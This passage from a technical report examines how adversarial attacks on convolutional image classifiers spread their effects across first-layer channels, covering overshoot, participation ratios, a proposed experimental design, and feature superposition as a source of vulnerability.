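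The correlation is also based on less data than it appears to be in the plots, because Coppola and Lee pool the rankings for set sizes from 1 to 15, which turns 16 kernels into 240 points. They themselves call for tests on more models and datasets.

### Sufficient and necessary channels

The swap identifies channels whose attacked values are sufficient to cause an error. To test whether those values are also necessary, an experimenter has to start from the attacked image, restore those channels to their clean values and see whether the correct label returns.

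Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, discuss both directions in a guide to replacing internal activations, mostly in language models. They show with simple logic gates that the two can give different answers. Applied to errors, with two channels A and B, their example works like this:

| When the error occurs | Attacked A in a clean run | Clean A in an attacked run |
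|---|---|---|
| If A or B has its attacked value | Error appears | Error remains |
| Only if both have their attacked values | No error | Error disappears |

In the top row, A is sufficient but not necessary, because B can cause the error without A. In the bottom row, the error requires A, but A alone does not cause it.

Within a single layer, the reverse test needs no new computation if the experimenter has already tried every set of channels. Restoring three clean channels in an attacked 16-channel layer gives the same mixture as swapping the other 13 attacked channels into the clean layer. The three channels are therefore necessary for most errors only if the other 13 have a low AEA. Coppola and Lee ran every set for MNIST and CIFAR-10, so one could use their results for the reverse test on both networks, although they don't analyse them this way. For Imagenette, they would also have to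 test sets of 28 channels.

The results for sets of seven channels suggest that an attack can cause errors through more than one set of channels. In a layer of 16 channels, each set of seven is disjoint from 36 others, so a collection in which every two sets overlap can contain at most half of all the sets. Most sets of seven had large effects on the output, so at least two of those sets share no channels. If each of the two changes the label on the same image, neither is necessary for that error.

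Ghorbani and Zou come closest to testing whether particular channels are necessary for an attack to succeed. They attacked Inception v3 with PGD aimed at randomly chosen classes, within an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255. They scored each of the network's 17,216 filters (each of which produces one channel) by its contribution to the difference between the attack's success rate and the network's accuracy on clean images. Holding the outputs of the 16 highest-scoring filters at their averages cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, about what random guessing among 1,000 classes would achieve. Clean accuracy fell from 74% to 67%.

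The attack evidently needed at least some of those filters to reach its target. But fixing a filter at its average is cruder than restoring its clean value for a particular image, and the network can still mislabel an image when the attack misses its target. Ghorbani and Zou also acknowledge that the altered network remains vulnerable to a new attack made with knowledge of the change. Such an attack could work through other filters.

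*DeepProv* (2025) provides related evidence about layers, using a method that repairs a network's internal activity under attack. Repairing a single early layer raised accuracy on attacked inputs by about 55% on average and provided about 85% of the improvement from repairing all layers. Early disturbances may therefore be necessary for many errors, but the result doesn't show how many channels carry the disturbances.

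### Mixtures that no image would produce

A mixed layer can be unlike anything the network computes from a real input. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of the first point with the second coordinate of the second gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. They prove that the same can happen with nearly any shape other than a box aligned with the axes.

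The problem is severe in ResNet-20's first layer, where almost certainly no image can produce the mixture. Each channel has 1,024 positions, so keeping 13 channels at their clean values imposes 13,312 conditions on an image with only 3,072 values. Unless the kernels are unusually redundant, only the clean image meets them all, and it also gives clean values in the three swapped channels.

This matters if the mixture triggers a computation that the attack does not. Suppose a later channel computes max(0, A − B − 1), and an attack raises both A and B from 0 to 2. The later channel stays at 0 under the attack, but swapping in only the attacked value of A raises it to 1. The experimenter would then find an effect that the full attack does not have.

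Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on the claim being made. Three attacked channels are enough to make this network fail, however strange the mixture. The claim that Auto-PGD normally fools the network through those three channels is stronger, and restoring the same channels in the attacked layer would help to test it. In the example, restoring A would change nothing, which would show that the attack did not depend on A.

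Another control is to swap in the same three channels from an image whose perturbation has been shuffled among the pixels. If the predicted labels stay the same, mixing clean and altered channels is not enough by itself to cause misclassification.

### Later layers and defended networks

Coppola and Lee tested only first layers, so their results don't show how many channels carry the error in later ones.

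Independent evidence also suggests that early layers matter. In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) retrained parts of several networks on attacked images while keeping the other parts fixed. On CIFAR-10, retraining the early layers made the networks robust, but retraining only the late layers did not. When they moved the cutoff through ResNet-18 one layer at a time, the first layer brought the largest gain, and the gains levelled off after the seventh. No single layer was enough, and on ImageNet the middle layers also played a large part.

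The results may not carry over to networks trained against attacks. *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022) compared the kernels of 71 such networks with those of normally trained networks of the same architectures. The kernels differed most in the deepest layers and in the first layer, where the defended networks consistently formed kernels that can remove part of a perturbation.

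In an extreme case, Mądry and colleagues found that their adversarially trained MNIST networks used only three of 32 first-layer kernels, each with a single non-zero weight. Any attack on such a network has to act through those three channels, so a concentrated effect would show only that the network ignores the rest of the layer, not that it has a weakness.

### Reconciling the swap with even activity near the output

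Bai and colleagues found that attacked images activate the channels of the second-to-last layer more evenly than clean images do. This may seem to contradict a result in which three channels are enough to make the network misclassify an image. The type of attack can't explain the difference, because both studies used gradient-based attacks with a fixed budget.

A disturbance that begins in three first-layer channels can spread to every channel in later layers. Consistent with this, Siddiqui and Breuel found that the features of clean and attacked images already differed after ResNet-50's first block and hardly overlapped after the fourth.

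The measurements also differ because activation frequency doesn't measure a channel's influence on the label. Suppose an attack raises each of 100 channels in the second-to-last layer by 0.1. If 95 of them have equal weights for the true and the wrong class, while the other five have weights that are 4 higher for the wrong class, those five cause the entire fall of 2 in the margin. The participation ratio is 100 for the changes but 5 for their effects on the margin. Changes spread evenly across a layer can therefore have an effect that is concentrated in a few of its channels. Yan and colleagues' finding that attacks tend to amplify channels that count against the correct class comes closer to measuring influence, but it doesn't give the number of channels needed to change the label.

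To test how these results are related, an experimenter could swap the worst three first-layer channels in one network and record the activity near its output. If that activity became as evenly spread across channels as it is under the full attack, the effect's start in a few channels and the widespread activity later would be two stages of the same process. Swapping channels in the second-to-last layer of the same network would then show how many of the active channels contribute to the error.

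## Comparing attacks without confusing type with size

A channel swap measures the damage that chosen channels do under one attack. Comparing results across attacks is harder because attacks rarely differ in only one respect. Coppola and Lee compared three attacks, and only Auto-PGD could break the network through a few channels. But Auto-PGD also had a different aim from the other two and probably made much larger perturbations.

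### Three attacks on one network

Coppola and Lee attacked the same trained ResNet-20 with Auto-PGD, Carlini-Wagner and HopSkipJump, and swapped the same sixteen first-layer channels each time, so differences between networks or layers can't explain the results.

| | Auto-PGD | Carlini-Wagner | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's access | Gradients | Gradients | Labels |
| Aim | Fixed budget | Minimum distance | Minimum distance |
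| Norm | ℓ∞, limit 8/255 | ℓ2 | Not stated |
| Accuracy under the full attack | 0% | 0.37% | 1.86% |
| Channels needed for a severe loss of accuracy | 3 of 16, in the worst sets | Almost all | Almost all |

Swapping all sixteen channels to their attacked values reproduces the full attack, so the effect on accuracy (AEA) must then reach at least 98% under each attack. Coppola and Lee came close to that level by swapping some sets of three channels under Auto-PGD, but only by swapping nearly the whole layer under the other two attacks.

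The effects on the logits (AEL) were much more alike across attacks. For sets of one, three and seven channels, Coppola and Lee plotted each set's AEL under one attack against its AEL under another. The effects differed in magnitude, but the correlations were very high. The sets ranked in almost the same order under all three attacks, even though Auto-PGD uses gradients and HopSkipJump does not.

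Coppola and Lee conclude that the same channels are most vulnerable to the attacks, but that the attacks affect the network through different mechanisms. They interpret the Carlini-Wagner and HopSkipJump perturbations as "more spread among the channels", so an experimenter has to swap more channels to do the same harm.

### Why the two scores can disagree

If one attack changes every channel in the same proportions as another but four times as strongly, each set's AEL will be about four times as large, at least while the changes are small. The ranking of the sets stays the same and the correlation is perfect. Unlike AEL, AEA has a threshold, because a label changes only when the margin falls below zero. The same fourfold difference can therefore raise a set's AEA from almost nothing to almost 100%.

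A difference in strength alone could therefore produce both of Coppola and Lee's findings. But the high correlations don't prove that the attacks affect the channels in the same proportions. Suppose that under attack A, three channels have an AEL of 10 and the other thirteen have an AEL of 1. Under attack B, the same three channels have an AEL of 1.9 and the other thirteen still have an AEL of 1. Every value under B equals 0.9 plus a tenth of the value under A, so the correlation is perfect. Yet the participation ratio, the effective number of channels sharing the effect, is 5.9 under A and 14.7 under B.

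These cases differ in whether the line through the plotted points passes through the origin. If it does, the two attacks divide their effects among the channels in the same way. If the line starts well above zero on attack B's axis, B's effect is more widely spread. An experimenter could check this with the swaps Coppola and Lee have already run, by dividing each channel's AEL by the sum over all sixteen and comparing these shares between attacks. The check would be imperfect, since the logits may not respond in proportion to a perturbation as large as Auto-PGD's, but it would test their interpretation more directly than AEA does.

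### Four differences at once

Carlini-Wagner is the most informative of the three attacks because it has the same access to the model as Auto-PGD but the same aim as HopSkipJump. It behaved like HopSkipJump, so in this experiment the split follows the attack's aim rather than its access.

Three attacks are too few to establish that aim is the cause, because Auto-PGD may also be the only one with an ℓ∞ perturbation. HopSkipJump has ℓ2 and ℓ∞ versions, and Coppola and Lee don't state which they used. The current documentation for their software, Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.attacks.evasion*, lists ℓ2 as the default. They probably used ℓ2, but they could have changed the setting or used a version with a different default.

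If HopSkipJump ran in its ℓ2 version, Auto-PGD differs from the other two attacks in both aim and norm. If it ran in its ℓ∞ version, it used the same norm as Auto-PGD and still needed almost all the channels, so the norm alone could not explain the contrast.

The documentation also lists defaults of 50 iterations for HopSkipJump and 100 label queries for its first gradient estimate. With the schedule Chen and colleagues published, 50 iterations use about 23,900 queries for these estimates. On a comparable ResNet, their runs had reached a median ℓ2 norm of 0.13 by 20,000 queries. If Coppola and Lee kept the defaults, random noise left over from an unfinished search is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for HopSkipJump's result.

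Carlini-Wagner's default confidence is zero, so its examples should barely cross the boundary. By default, it also runs only ten iterations in each round of the search for the constant *c*, compared with 500 in the settings described earlier. The library adds a line search to each iteration, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but the perturbations could still be larger than necessary. Coppola and Lee don't report the perturbation sizes for either minimum-distance attack.

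Results from similar networks suggest how much the sizes may differ. In Chen and colleagues' test, the ℓ∞ version of HopSkipJump needed a median change of 0.005 after 20,000 queries. Auto-PGD's limit of 8/255, or 0.031, is about six times as large. Even after 1,000 queries, about 70% of the HopSkipJump examples lay within 8/255 of the original image. For a typical CIFAR-10 image, Auto-PGD is therefore allowed a change several times larger than it needs, and it keeps increasing the loss after the label has changed.

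### How overshoot changes the number of channels needed

This report's own example shows how equally concentrated attacks can give opposite results for accuracy. Suppose an image has a clean margin of 1 and the effects of the sixteen channels on the margin are additive. Under both attacks, the channels have the same shares as in the earlier participation-ratio example: 15%, 12% and 10% for the top three and about 4.85% for each of the other thirteen. The fixed-budget attack lowers the margin by 10, while the minimum-distance attack lowers it by 1.1 and stops.

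| | Fixed budget | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in margin with all 16 channels | 10 | 1.1 |
| Final margin | −9 | −0.1 |
| Fall in margin from the top three channels | 3.7 | 0.41 |
| Label after swapping the top three | Wrong | Correct |
| Fewest channels that change the label | 1 | 15 |

The participation ratio is 12.9 in both columns because the two attacks divide their effects among the channels identically. An experimenter who looked only at AEA would still call the fixed-budget attack concentrated and the minimum-distance attack widespread.

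The general rule is short. If the clean margin is *m* and the full attack lowers it by *D*, a set of channels with a share *s* of the effect changes the label only when *sD* > *m*, or

*s* > *m*/*D* = *m*/(*m* + *o*),

where *o* is the overshoot, the distance of the final margin below zero. With no overshoot, the required share is 100%. With an overshoot as large as the clean margin, it is 50%, and with nine times the clean margin, as in the fixed-budget column, it is 10%.

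An attack that stops just past the boundary will therefore need almost all the channels unless a few of them carry almost the whole effect. Suppose three channels have shares of 30%, 25% and 20%, and the other thirteen divide the remaining 25% equally. The participation ratio is only about 5, but a minimum-distance attack that lowers the margin from 1 to −0.1 still needs twelve of the sixteen channels. If an attack needs nearly all the channels, its effect is not extremely concentrated, but it could still be either moderately concentrated or evenly spread.

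### Fitting the example to the results

A fall of 10 illustrates the principle, but it doesn't match Coppola and Lee's other results. With a fall that large, the strongest channel could change the label by itself, and so could any three channels together, because even the three weakest would lower the margin by 1.45. In the real network, no single channel lowered accuracy by more than 19%, and most sets of three lowered it only slightly.

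A fall of 5 in the margin comes closer to Coppola and Lee's results. The top three channels would lower the margin by 1.85 and the three weakest by only 0.73, so some sets of three would change the label and others would not. But even at a fall of 4, every set of seven would change the label, whereas Coppola and Lee found a few sets of seven with almost no effect. Auto-PGD's real effects are probably spread less evenly across channels than in the example.

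The following shares, also chosen for this report, fit better: 15% for each of three channels, 7% for each of five and 2.5% for each of the remaining eight. The participation ratio is 10.3. If the clean margin is again 1 and the fixed-budget attack lowers it by 4, the results are:

| Channels swapped | Sets that change the label, fixed budget | Sets that change the label, minimum distance |
|---|---|---|
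| 1 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| 3 | 70 of 560 | 0 of 560 |
| 7 | 11,292 of 11,440 | 0 of 11,440 |
| 14 | 120 of 120 | 28 of 120 |

The fixed-budget column shows the main features of the Auto-PGD results: single channels do little damage, a minority of sets of three are very damaging, and a few sets of seven are harmless. The minimum-distance column matches the finding that Carlini-Wagner and HopSkipJump need almost the whole layer. The two columns use the same shares and differ only in how far the attack lowers the margin.

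This fit makes overshoot a possible explanation but doesn't prove it, because other shares would fit as well, including different shares for each attack. The table also describes a single image, while AEA averages over images whose margins and channel shares vary.

Real networks are not additive either. A ReLU in a later layer may respond only when several channels change together, which would make their combined effect larger than the sum of their individual effects. A second channel may add nothing because the first has already saturated a later unit. Since the CIFAR-10 network has ten classes, a swap can produce a wrong label that the full attack would not, so the fall in the margin over one particular class doesn't fully determine AEA.

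### Changing the length of a finished perturbation

An experimenter can separate a perturbation's length from its direction without designing a new attack. Multiplying the perturbation by a number *t* changes its length and keeps its direction. It also multiplies the change in every first-layer channel by *t*, because that change is the channel's kernel convolved with the perturbation. Batch normalisation during inference preserves this scaling because its scales and constants are fixed. The longer and shorter perturbations therefore divide their first-layer changes among the channels in the same proportions, although later layers may respond differently.

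This suggests two tests. The first shortens each Auto-PGD perturbation until the image is barely past the boundary, then repeats the swaps. If swapping the worst three channels no longer causes errors, the earlier errors depended on the overshoot. If it still causes errors, those channels must account for nearly all of the effect on the margin along that direction, which would be strong evidence that the effect is concentrated in a few channels.

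The other test lengthens each Carlini-Wagner or HopSkipJump perturbation until its margin is as negative as Auto-PGD's on the same image. This is the more useful test of Coppola and Lee's reading. If swapping a few channels is then enough to make the network misclassify the image, the original perturbations were too short for a few channels to do it. If the experimenter still has to swap almost the whole layer, the effects of these perturbations are more spread out than Auto-PGD's.

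Lengthening the perturbation will push some pixel values below 0 or above 1, and clipping them changes its direction. The margin may also stop falling as the perturbation extends in a straight line past the boundary, so some images may never reach Auto-PGD's final margin. The experimenter should report how many images this affects and compare the attacks only on images whose margins can be matched.

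Raising the confidence parameter *κ* in the Carlini-Wagner attack also increases the overshoot. In the additive model, the required share is *m*/(*m* + *κ*), so three channels with 45% of the effect should start to change labels when *κ* exceeds about 1.2 times the clean margin. Running the attack at several values of *κ* would show whether the number of channels needed falls gradually, as the overshoot explanation predicts. Unlike lengthening the perturbation, raising *κ* lets the attack choose a new direction, so comparing the two methods would show whether going further past the boundary changes which channels matter.

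### Do attack families leave different traces?

Research outside channel studies shows that attacks can leave recognisable patterns, but these patterns don't correspond neatly to the attacker's access to the model. In *PRAT*, Ambati, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) trained a network to identify which of 13 attacks had produced an image. They generated more than 180,000 attacked ImageNet images, targeting three classifiers. Their network first estimates the perturbation by reconstructing a cleaner image and subtracting it from the attacked one. It then classifies the attack using both this estimate and the attacked image.

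The network identified the correct attack for 80.1% of test images, compared with about 7.7% for random guessing. It identified the correct family for 84.7%, choosing among gradient-based, decision-based and universal attacks (which use one perturbation for many images). A version trained only on attacks against ResNet-50 identified 75.4% of new attacks on that model, 73.6% of attacks on DenseNet-121 and 69.8% on Inception v3. Much of the trace therefore comes from the attack algorithm rather than the network under attack.

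The network's errors are more informative about the role of access. Among the gradient-based attacks, it mostly confused Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool and NewtonFool with one another, and all three search for small perturbations. Ambati and colleagues list DeepFool under ℓ∞ and the other two under ℓ2, so a shared norm does not explain the confusion. Attacks with similar aims apparently leave similar traces, which is consistent with how Coppola and Lee's results split.

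The Boundary Attack overlapped with other attacks more than any other method did. It is also the only decision-based attack in the dataset that refines its perturbation by following the classifier's decision boundary. The others add random noise, blur the image or reduce its contrast, and leave patterns that are easy to recognise. The family score may therefore reflect the difference between optimised perturbations and ordinary image damage more than the difference between using gradients and using labels. The family labels are also inconsistent, since the noise and blur attacks are decision-based in the paper's text but gradient-based in its summary table.

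Perturbation size also affected the results. Ambati and colleagues identified the fast gradient sign method in 74.9% of cases when its perturbation limit was 2 and in 94.5% when the limit was 16, although the algorithm and its access to gradients were the same. When they tested the network on attacks missing from its training data, it chose the correct family only 57.2% of the time, so even the differences between families did not generalise well.

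A recognisable pattern in the pixels doesn't show how many channels carry its effect. Two perturbations may cause the error through the same channels but look different because one contains noise that doesn't affect the margin. Perturbations that look alike may also act on different channels if the network is sensitive to small differences between them.

Kotyan and Vargas (2021), in *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images*, compared PGD with Pixel Attack on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Pixel Attack is a black-box method that makes large changes to a few pixels. They drew saliency maps, which show how strongly the output responds to each input pixel, and activation maps, which show where in the image the last convolutional layer's activations support a class.

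PGD spread the saliency around the original region of interest and weakened the layer's response to the correct class. Pixel Attack instead drew the response towards the changed pixels or away from them. The maps describe locations in the image, and the activation maps combine all the channels of a layer, so the spread of a response across the image does not show how many channels it involves. The more diffuse effect of the gradient-based attack here therefore does not necessarily contradict Coppola and Lee's finding that gradient-based attacks had the less diffuse effect.

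Kotyan and Vargas also compared attacks that differ in both access and norm. PGD used gradients and an ℓ∞ limit, whereas Pixel Attack used no gradients and limited the number of changed pixels, so the norm alone could explain the contrast between diffuse and local effects. They judged this contrast by inspecting example maps and didn't measure its size across a test set.

In *Attack-Centric Approach for Evaluating Transferability of Adversarial Samples in Machine Learning Models*, Idika and Akturk (2021) varied the norm within the same attack. They made adversarial examples from 500 CIFAR-10 images with 40 combinations of attack and norm, then tested them on three convolutional networks. In general, the ℓ∞ version of an attack fooled other networks more often than its ℓ2 or ℓ1 version. All versions of an attack have the same access to the model, so access can't explain this difference.

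Perturbation size may explain the difference Idika and Akturk found between norms, because they used a limit of 1.0 for every norm. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ limit of 1.0 allows any change at all, and the perturbation's ℓ2 norm could be as large as 55. An ℓ2 limit of 1.0 allows a change of only about 0.018 per value if the attack spreads it evenly. Idika and Akturk also found that the ℓ∞ examples were less similar to the original images, as one would expect from larger perturbations. Giving two norms the same numerical limit therefore does not match the attacks in size.

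The layer measurements by Yun and colleagues are consistent with this. PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks both use gradients, but PGD examples exceeded the study's growth bound more often. In these comparisons, attacks with the same access to the model can have considerably different effects when their aims or sizes differ.

### A fair test of access and aim

A fair test has to vary access and aim separately while keeping the norm and the overshoot the same. Auto-PGD, Carlini-Wagner and HopSkipJump cover three of the four combinations. The fourth is an attack that uses only labels but goes well past the boundary. Published label-only attacks with a fixed budget usually stop when the label changes, so they don't control the overshoot. An experimenter can create the missing attack by running HopSkipJump to the boundary and then lengthening its perturbation.

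| | Attacker has gradients | Attacker has labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Well past the boundary | Auto-PGD; lengthened Carlini-Wagner | Lengthened HopSkipJump |
| Just past the boundary | Carlini-Wagner with *κ* = 0; shortened Auto-PGD | HopSkipJump |

Auto-PGD can change direction after it crosses the boundary, whereas lengthened HopSkipJump keeps the direction it had. Comparing only those two would mix the effect of access with the effect of continuing to optimise, so the lengthened Carlini-Wagner attack is also needed. It keeps its direction too, so comparing it with lengthened HopSkipJump isolates the effect of access much better. Comparing it with Auto-PGD shows whether aiming for a high loss selects different channels.

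All attacks should use the same norm. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox includes ℓ2 and ℓ∞ versions of all three, so an experimenter could run the comparison once in each norm. That would separate the effect of the norm from the effects of access and aim, which isn't possible with Coppola and Lee's three attacks.

To match overshoot, the experimenter should scale every perturbation of the same image to reach the same final margin. One test could lower the margin by 1.1 times its clean value and another by 4 times. A label-only attacker can't see the margin, but the experimenter can use it to set the perturbation's length after the attack has found its direction.

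Attacks matched on final margin will usually have perturbations of different lengths. A perturbation in a noisy direction has to be longer to lower the margin by the same amount, and the extra length may disturb channels without contributing to the error. If the attacks were matched on length instead, the noisy one would overshoot the decision boundary by less. The study should therefore report both margin and length, but match the margin when the question is which channels cause the error.

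The main result should be each channel's share of the fall in the margin, not AEA. For each image, the experimenter can fix the wrong class that the full attack reaches and measure the margin as the true class's logit minus the wrong class's logit. The Shapley value, a game-theoretic formula that Ghorbani and Zou applied to neurons, can then divide the total fall among the channels. These shares always add up to the total, even when channels interact.

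With sixteen channels, the calculation requires the logits for all 65,536 mixtures, including the clean and fully attacked layers. For each image, the experimenter can then compute the participation ratio and the combined share of the three largest contributions. Some channels may raise the margin, which makes their contributions negative. The study should report these separately, because a ratio based on absolute values would count a channel that counteracts the attack as one that shares its effect.

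HopSkipJump needs to be run with at least three query budgets, such as 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000, to cover both rough and nearly finished perturbations. If its channel shares approach those of Carlini-Wagner as the number of queries grows, the difference at small budgets came from an incomplete search, not from a lasting effect of the attacker's access to the model.

The experimenter should also repeat the test on several ResNet-20 networks trained from different random starts, and in early, middle and late layers. More images or channel sets from one network can't show whether the pattern recurs in another. If a layer has too many channels to test every mixture, the experimenter can estimate the same contributions by swapping the channels in randomly sampled orders.

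The possible outcomes would support different conclusions:

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Shares agree across all attacks at the same overshoot and norm | Neither access nor aim affects concentration; size or norm explains the original contrast |
| Auto-PGD is more concentrated than lengthened Carlini-Wagner | Seeking a high loss selects different channels, beyond the effect of overshoot |
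| HopSkipJump is more widespread only with few queries | The difference comes from noise in an unfinished search |
| HopSkipJump remains more widespread at every budget | Label-only attacks find different solutions, even after long searches |
| Shares differ between the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ versions | The norm affects concentration |
| The result changes between trained networks | The pattern depends on the individual network and is not a general property of the attacks |

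Several of these results could occur together; for example, overshoot might explain most of the difference in AEA while the norm causes a smaller difference in the channel shares. A fourth-row result would also need careful interpretation, because two attacks can reach boundary points at similar distances through different channels. Running each attack several times on the same image would show whether the difference between HopSkipJump and Carlini-Wagner is larger than the variation between runs of the same attack.

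Overshoot is the most likely reason for the contrast in AEA, given the existing evidence. Carlini-Wagner's results resemble HopSkipJump's even though it uses gradients, and Auto-PGD's budget is several times what a typical image requires. The norm remains a serious alternative explanation as long as the version of HopSkipJump is unknown. Coppola and Lee's claim that the minimum-distance attacks spread their effects more widely would hold up if Auto-PGD kept a higher share of its effect in its top few channels at the same final margin. Even then, a difference between Auto-PGD and Carlini-Wagner would not separate gradient-based from decision-based attacks, because both use gradients.

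## Choosing between channels and feature directions as the unit

The participation ratio depends on which units an experimenter uses to describe a layer's activity, and channels are only one choice. Suppose an attack changes four channels by (½, ½, ½, ½). The changes sum to 2 and their squares sum to 1, so the ratio is 2²/1 = 4, the highest possible value for four channels.

The same change has different coordinates along four other perpendicular axes: (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½). It has a length of 1 and lies exactly along the first axis, so its coordinates become (1, 0, 0, 0) and its participation ratio becomes 1, even though the attack and the network are the same.

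The choice of axes also affects how to interpret a channel swap. If the rest of the network responds only to movement along one direction, and that direction is spread equally over four channels, each channel carries a quarter of the effect. A minimum-distance attack that barely crosses the decision boundary then needs all four channels, even though it acts along one direction. Coppola and Lee found that two of their attacks needed almost the whole layer, which is compatible with each attack acting along a single direction that runs across many channels.

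Any perturbation looks perfectly concentrated if the experimenter draws an axis along it afterward. A low ratio is therefore informative only if the experimenter chose the axes for reasons that don't depend on the attack.

### Why channels are not arbitrary axes

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, explain when it makes sense to study a layer's individual coordinates. In some layers, one could rotate the activations and undo the rotation in the next layer's weights without changing the network's outputs. The individual coordinates of such a layer have no special meaning. A ReLU rules out this kind of rotation because it acts on each coordinate separately. The layer then has what Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis, which encourages features to line up with single coordinates but doesn't guarantee it.

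Convolutional channels form a privileged basis, unlike the coordinates of a transformer's residual stream, the running representation that its layers read and update. A participation ratio across a CLS token's entries would therefore be hard to interpret. Islam and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing CLS tokens with cosine similarity, which stays the same under rotation.

Random axes provide a baseline. In a layer of 16 channels, a change in a random direction has an average participation ratio of 1 + 15 × 2/π, or about 10.5. A measured ratio of 10 is therefore no evidence that channels are natural units for the attack, but a ratio of 3 would be unlikely to occur by chance.

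### Superposition and interference

When a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, even a privileged basis can't give each feature its own channel. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the network kept only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

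The cost is interference. Let *v*ᵢ be the direction of feature *i*, with length 1, and *a*ᵢ its activation. The layer's activity is *h* = Σ *a*ᵢ*v*ᵢ, and reading out feature *j* gives

*v*ⱼ · *h* = *a*ⱼ + Σ over *i* ≠ *j* of *a*ᵢ (*v*ⱼ · *v*ᵢ).

The first term is the feature's own activation. The sum is interference from other active features, and it is zero only if their directions are at right angles to *v*ⱼ or their contributions cancel.

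In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart and have a dot product of 0.31, while non-neighbouring directions are 144° apart and have a dot product of −0.81. Suppose feature 1 is absent and its two neighbours each have an activation of 0.5. The readout for feature 1 is 2 × 0.5 × 0.31 = 0.31, while the readout for each neighbour is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.81, or about 0.10. The absent feature therefore has the highest readout. Ordinary inputs rarely activate both neighbours together, and a ReLU can filter out weak interference, but an attacker can search for inputs that activate such combinations.

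### The best perturbation in a bottleneck network

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out how an attacker can best exploit interference between classes. Their simplest network compresses the input into a few dimensions, *h* = *Ex*, and computes the logit of each class *c* as *z*_c = *w*_c · *h*. It has fewer dimensions than classes, so the class directions *w*_c have to overlap. To move an input from its true class *y* towards a wrong class *k*, the best ℓ2 perturbation of a given length is

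*δ* ∝ *E*ᵀ(*w*ₖ − *w*ᵧ).

A perturbation *δ* changes *h* by *Eδ*, so the gap *z*ₖ − *z*ᵧ grows by (*w*ₖ − *w*ᵧ) · *Eδ*. This equals *δ* · *E*ᵀ(*w*ₖ − *w*ᵧ), the dot product of the perturbation with a fixed vector. For a perturbation of a given length, the gap grows most when *δ* points in the same direction as that vector.

For a single input value, the result becomes

*δ*ᵢ ∝ *v*ᵢ · (*w*ₖ − *w*ᵧ),

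where *v*ᵢ is now the direction in which input *i* moves the bottleneck. The vector *w*ₖ − *w*ᵧ is perpendicular to the boundary between the two classes. The attack therefore changes each input in proportion to how directly that input pushes the bottleneck across the boundary, even if the input is evidence for some third class. An ℓ∞ attack would keep only the signs and change every overlapping input by the full budget.

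Stevinson and colleagues illustrate this with two networks that each have three classes and two dimensions. In both, class 1 has the direction (1, 0) and class 2 has (0, 1), and each class has one input, which moves the bottleneck along that class's direction. Only the direction of class 3 differs. For an attack from class 1 to class 2, the formula gives:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
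| Direction of class 3 | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| Relative change to the three inputs | (−1, 1, 0) | (−1, 1, −1.41) |
| Participation ratio across inputs | 2 | 2.9 |
| Participation ratio across bottleneck coordinates | 2 | 2 |
| Perturbation length that moves the gap by 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

In the second network, the attack makes its largest change to the input for class 3, which is neither the true class nor the target. Interference makes that input useful to the attacker, who can succeed with a 29% shorter perturbation. Both networks store three features in two dimensions, so the amount of superposition alone doesn't determine how vulnerable a network is.

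Both attacks move the bottleneck along one direction, (−1, 1). Rotating all the directions in the bottleneck by 45° would turn this into a change in a single coordinate and lower the ratio across coordinates from 2 to 1. Stevinson and colleagues prove that such a rotation leaves the best input perturbation unchanged, because it preserves every dot product. The bottleneck has no ReLU and therefore no privileged basis, so we can't learn anything about the attack from the ratio across its coordinates.

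### Tests on synthetic data

To test the formula, Stevinson and colleagues made inputs that contain separate evidence for each class and defined the true class as the one with the most evidence. They could therefore recompute the true class after an attack and count only attacks that fooled the network without changing the true class.

The average cosine similarity between PGD's perturbations and the predicted ones was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions averaged 0.00. Adding a ReLU after the final layer left the averages for the two larger networks at 0.96 and 0.92.

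PGD perturbations were likely to agree closely with the predicted perturbation, because in a linear network the prediction is the gradient of the difference between two logits, and PGD follows gradients. Random directions are also a weak baseline, because a perturbation that moves an input into class *k* must have a positive component along the predicted direction. An independent replication used a stricter baseline of random perturbations that changed the label. Their cosine similarity with the prediction averaged 0.64 in the six-class network and 0.21 in the 90-class network, while PGD's was close to 1 in both.

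Experiments that changed the amount of superposition are more informative. With one dimension per class, Stevinson and colleagues found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts. They also varied the number of classes per dimension and measured accuracy under attack:

| Classes per dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional bottleneck | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five-dimensional bottleneck | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

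Adding classes also makes the task harder, but that can't explain the whole decline, because accuracy was 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions and 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions. The replication found the same downward trend, though its figures differed by up to about 20 percentage points.

Interference may also explain why attacks transfer between models. Stevinson and colleagues trained ten networks from different random starts on each of three kinds of data, then compared the class directions of all 45 pairs of networks. When the inputs were independent, the networks arranged their classes differently and only 5% of attacks transferred. Correlating the inputs in pairs raised the transfer rate to 33%. When the correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% of attacks transferred. The replication found the same ordering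 of transfer rates.

### Tests on image classifiers

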